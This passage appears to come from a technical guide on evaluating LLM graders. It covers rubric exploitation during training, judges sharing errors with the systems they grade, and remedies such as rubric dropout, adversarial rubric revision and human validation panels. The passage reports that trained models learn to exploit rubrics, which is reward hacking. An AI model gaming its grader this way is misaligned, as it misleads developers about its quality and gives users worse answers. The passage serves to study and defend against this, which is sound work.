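Changing which model makes the final judgment can greatly change the result. Qin and colleagues took 45 answers written to exploit rubrics and asked three models whether each answer broke the rules on honest use of the evidence. With the same rubrics, answers and rubric scores, the measured rate of exploitation was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate human check, labels matched on 38 of 40 items. This suggests the labels are reliable on typical items, but 40 items can't settle which model was right about the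 19 answers that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged and Opus 5 didn't.

None of these four studies had independent raters compare the trained and untrained models' answers without a rubric. That comparison would be the most direct test of whether people also think the answers got worse.

### One model that ranks and judges

Some search engines use an LLM to rank documents, and researchers may use an LLM to judge whether those documents are relevant. If both are the same model, the evaluation is circular, because the search engine and the judge make the same mistakes.

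Suppose each search has two candidate documents, and people find only one of them relevant. An LLM judge picks the right one 80% of the time. System A uses the same model to choose, so it always picks the same document as the judge. System B is right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. The judge agrees with B on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of searches.

| | Right according to people | Right according to the judge |
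| --- | --- | --- |
| System A | 80% | 100% |
| System B | 90% | 74% |
| A perfect system | 100% | 80% |

No system can beat A in this evaluation, however good it is. The LLM judges in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* produced this kind of ranking, placing every LLM-based search system above reference systems that people had preferred.

A different model can rank A and B correctly as the judge, but only if its errors are weakly correlated with A's. If the judge is also right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to A's, it gives A 68% and B 74%. The order reverses once the correlation exceeds about 0.19. Hossain and colleagues tested three frontier judges from different companies and found an average error correlation of 0.56. At that level, A would score 86%.

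An LLM judge can be more accurate than the search engine it grades because it can have more time and information. A search engine has to respond almost at once, while a judge can take a minute over each document and use a person's description of what the searcher wanted. This advantage lasts at least until the developer trains the search engine on the judge's verdicts, which also passes on the judge's remaining mistakes.

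The objection is also weaker when none of the systems uses the judge's model or learned from its output, because no such link then biases the judge's errors towards one of them. Human raters should judge at least a sample of the outputs whenever a comparison includes a system that is related to the judge or may be better than it.

### Making the grader harder to exploit

*Rubric Dropout* tests a remedy. At each training step, the researchers ignored a random 30% or 50% of the rubric's criteria, so no criterion always counted towards the reward. They scored all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. Averaged over steps 400 to 600, dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's score from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical test and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science test.

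Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On the science questions, Sonnet's score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping near step 200 would have worked better, since even the model trained without dropout scored 67.5% at its peak. But to know when to stop, the developer has to keep measuring with something other than the training judge, whose score may never fall.

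Dropping criteria one at a time works less well when they overlap. If two criteria cover nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both disappear only 25% of the time. Dropping them as a pair raises this to 50% and gave better results in the experiments. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

A developer can also attack the rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor*, one LLM agent writes an answer that gets full marks despite a serious defect, another confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds. Judges picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time with the resulting rubrics, compared with 70.1% with rubrics written in one attempt. The same model plays all these roles, though, so the method may miss defects the model doesn't detect.

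Asking for a better rubric helps less. When Qin and colleagues told three models that their rubrics should reward faithful use of the evidence, the rubrics were still exploited on 22% to 49% of the 45 hardest tasks.

Using separate judges for training and testing is worthwhile even though they share some errors, but the separation stops working if the developer also uses the test judge to make choices. Suppose 30 checkpoints are equally good and each test score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The best score will be about two points too high on average. The developer can choose the checkpoint with one judge, but should report its quality from fresh human ratings, or at least from a judge that wasn't used to choose it.

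Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without it. This gap closes as the model learns to do what the rubric asks. In all four main runs, it stopped closing within 100 steps of the peak in the reference score. The method can't detect anything missing from the rubric, because the answers it uses for comparison are written to follow the rubric.

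### Fresh ratings of optimised answers

The panel has to rate new answers from the optimised system, produced the same way as the answers users will see. If users see the best of ten answers, the panel should rate that answer, not one picked at random from the ten.

Two groups of raters can show whether the fault is in the grader or in its rubric. One group applies the rubric, and the other picks the better of two answers without seeing the rubric. If the first group disagrees with the grader, the grader is misapplying the rubric. If the first group agrees with the grader but the second prefers the system as it was before it was optimised against the grader, the rubric is probably missing something that people care about.

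For the comparison without a rubric, raters should see the old and new systems' answers to the same question, unlabelled and in random order. If they prefer the old answer on 120 of 200 questions, the 95% interval is 53% to 67%, which is enough to show that training did harm. Because rating every checkpoint this way would be expensive, a developer can use a stronger judge for regular monitoring and save the panel for the final system and any point where the stronger judge's scores start to diverge from those of the training grader.

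The developer should also read some of the answers. Wang and colleagues suggest comparing high-scoring answers from early and late in training, noting any feature that has become more common, and counting it at several checkpoints in between. A developer who looks only at the last checkpoint can see that something went wrong but not when it started.

### When to validate again

What the developer needs to repeat depends on what has changed.

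| Change | Rerun the grader on stored answers? | Collect new human ratings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grader's model, prompt or settings | Yes | Only if the developer tuned the grader on the stored answers |
| Rubric | Yes | Yes, using the new rubric |
| System's training, prompt or method of selecting answers | No, they come from the old system | Yes, for the new system's answers |
| Kinds of question that users ask | No, they answer the old questions | Yes, for answers to the new questions |

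Stored answers should include some from optimised systems. Otherwise, a new grader could do well on them while missing faults that systems have already learned to exploit. The panel's instructions and working conditions should also stay the same.

Small changes to a system can seem too minor to justify a new human panel. Regularly sending a random sample of outputs to human raters avoids having to decide after each change. Texas does this with its school tests, sending a random tenth of the answers to human scorers.

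A much smaller sample can work for a chatbot. In the running example, the grader wrongly passed 10% of all answers before training and 23% afterwards. If people rate 25 random answers a week, two weeks of ratings should contain about five wrong passes at the old rate and 11 or 12 at the new one. If the rate had not changed, there would be only about a 1% chance of finding 11 or more.
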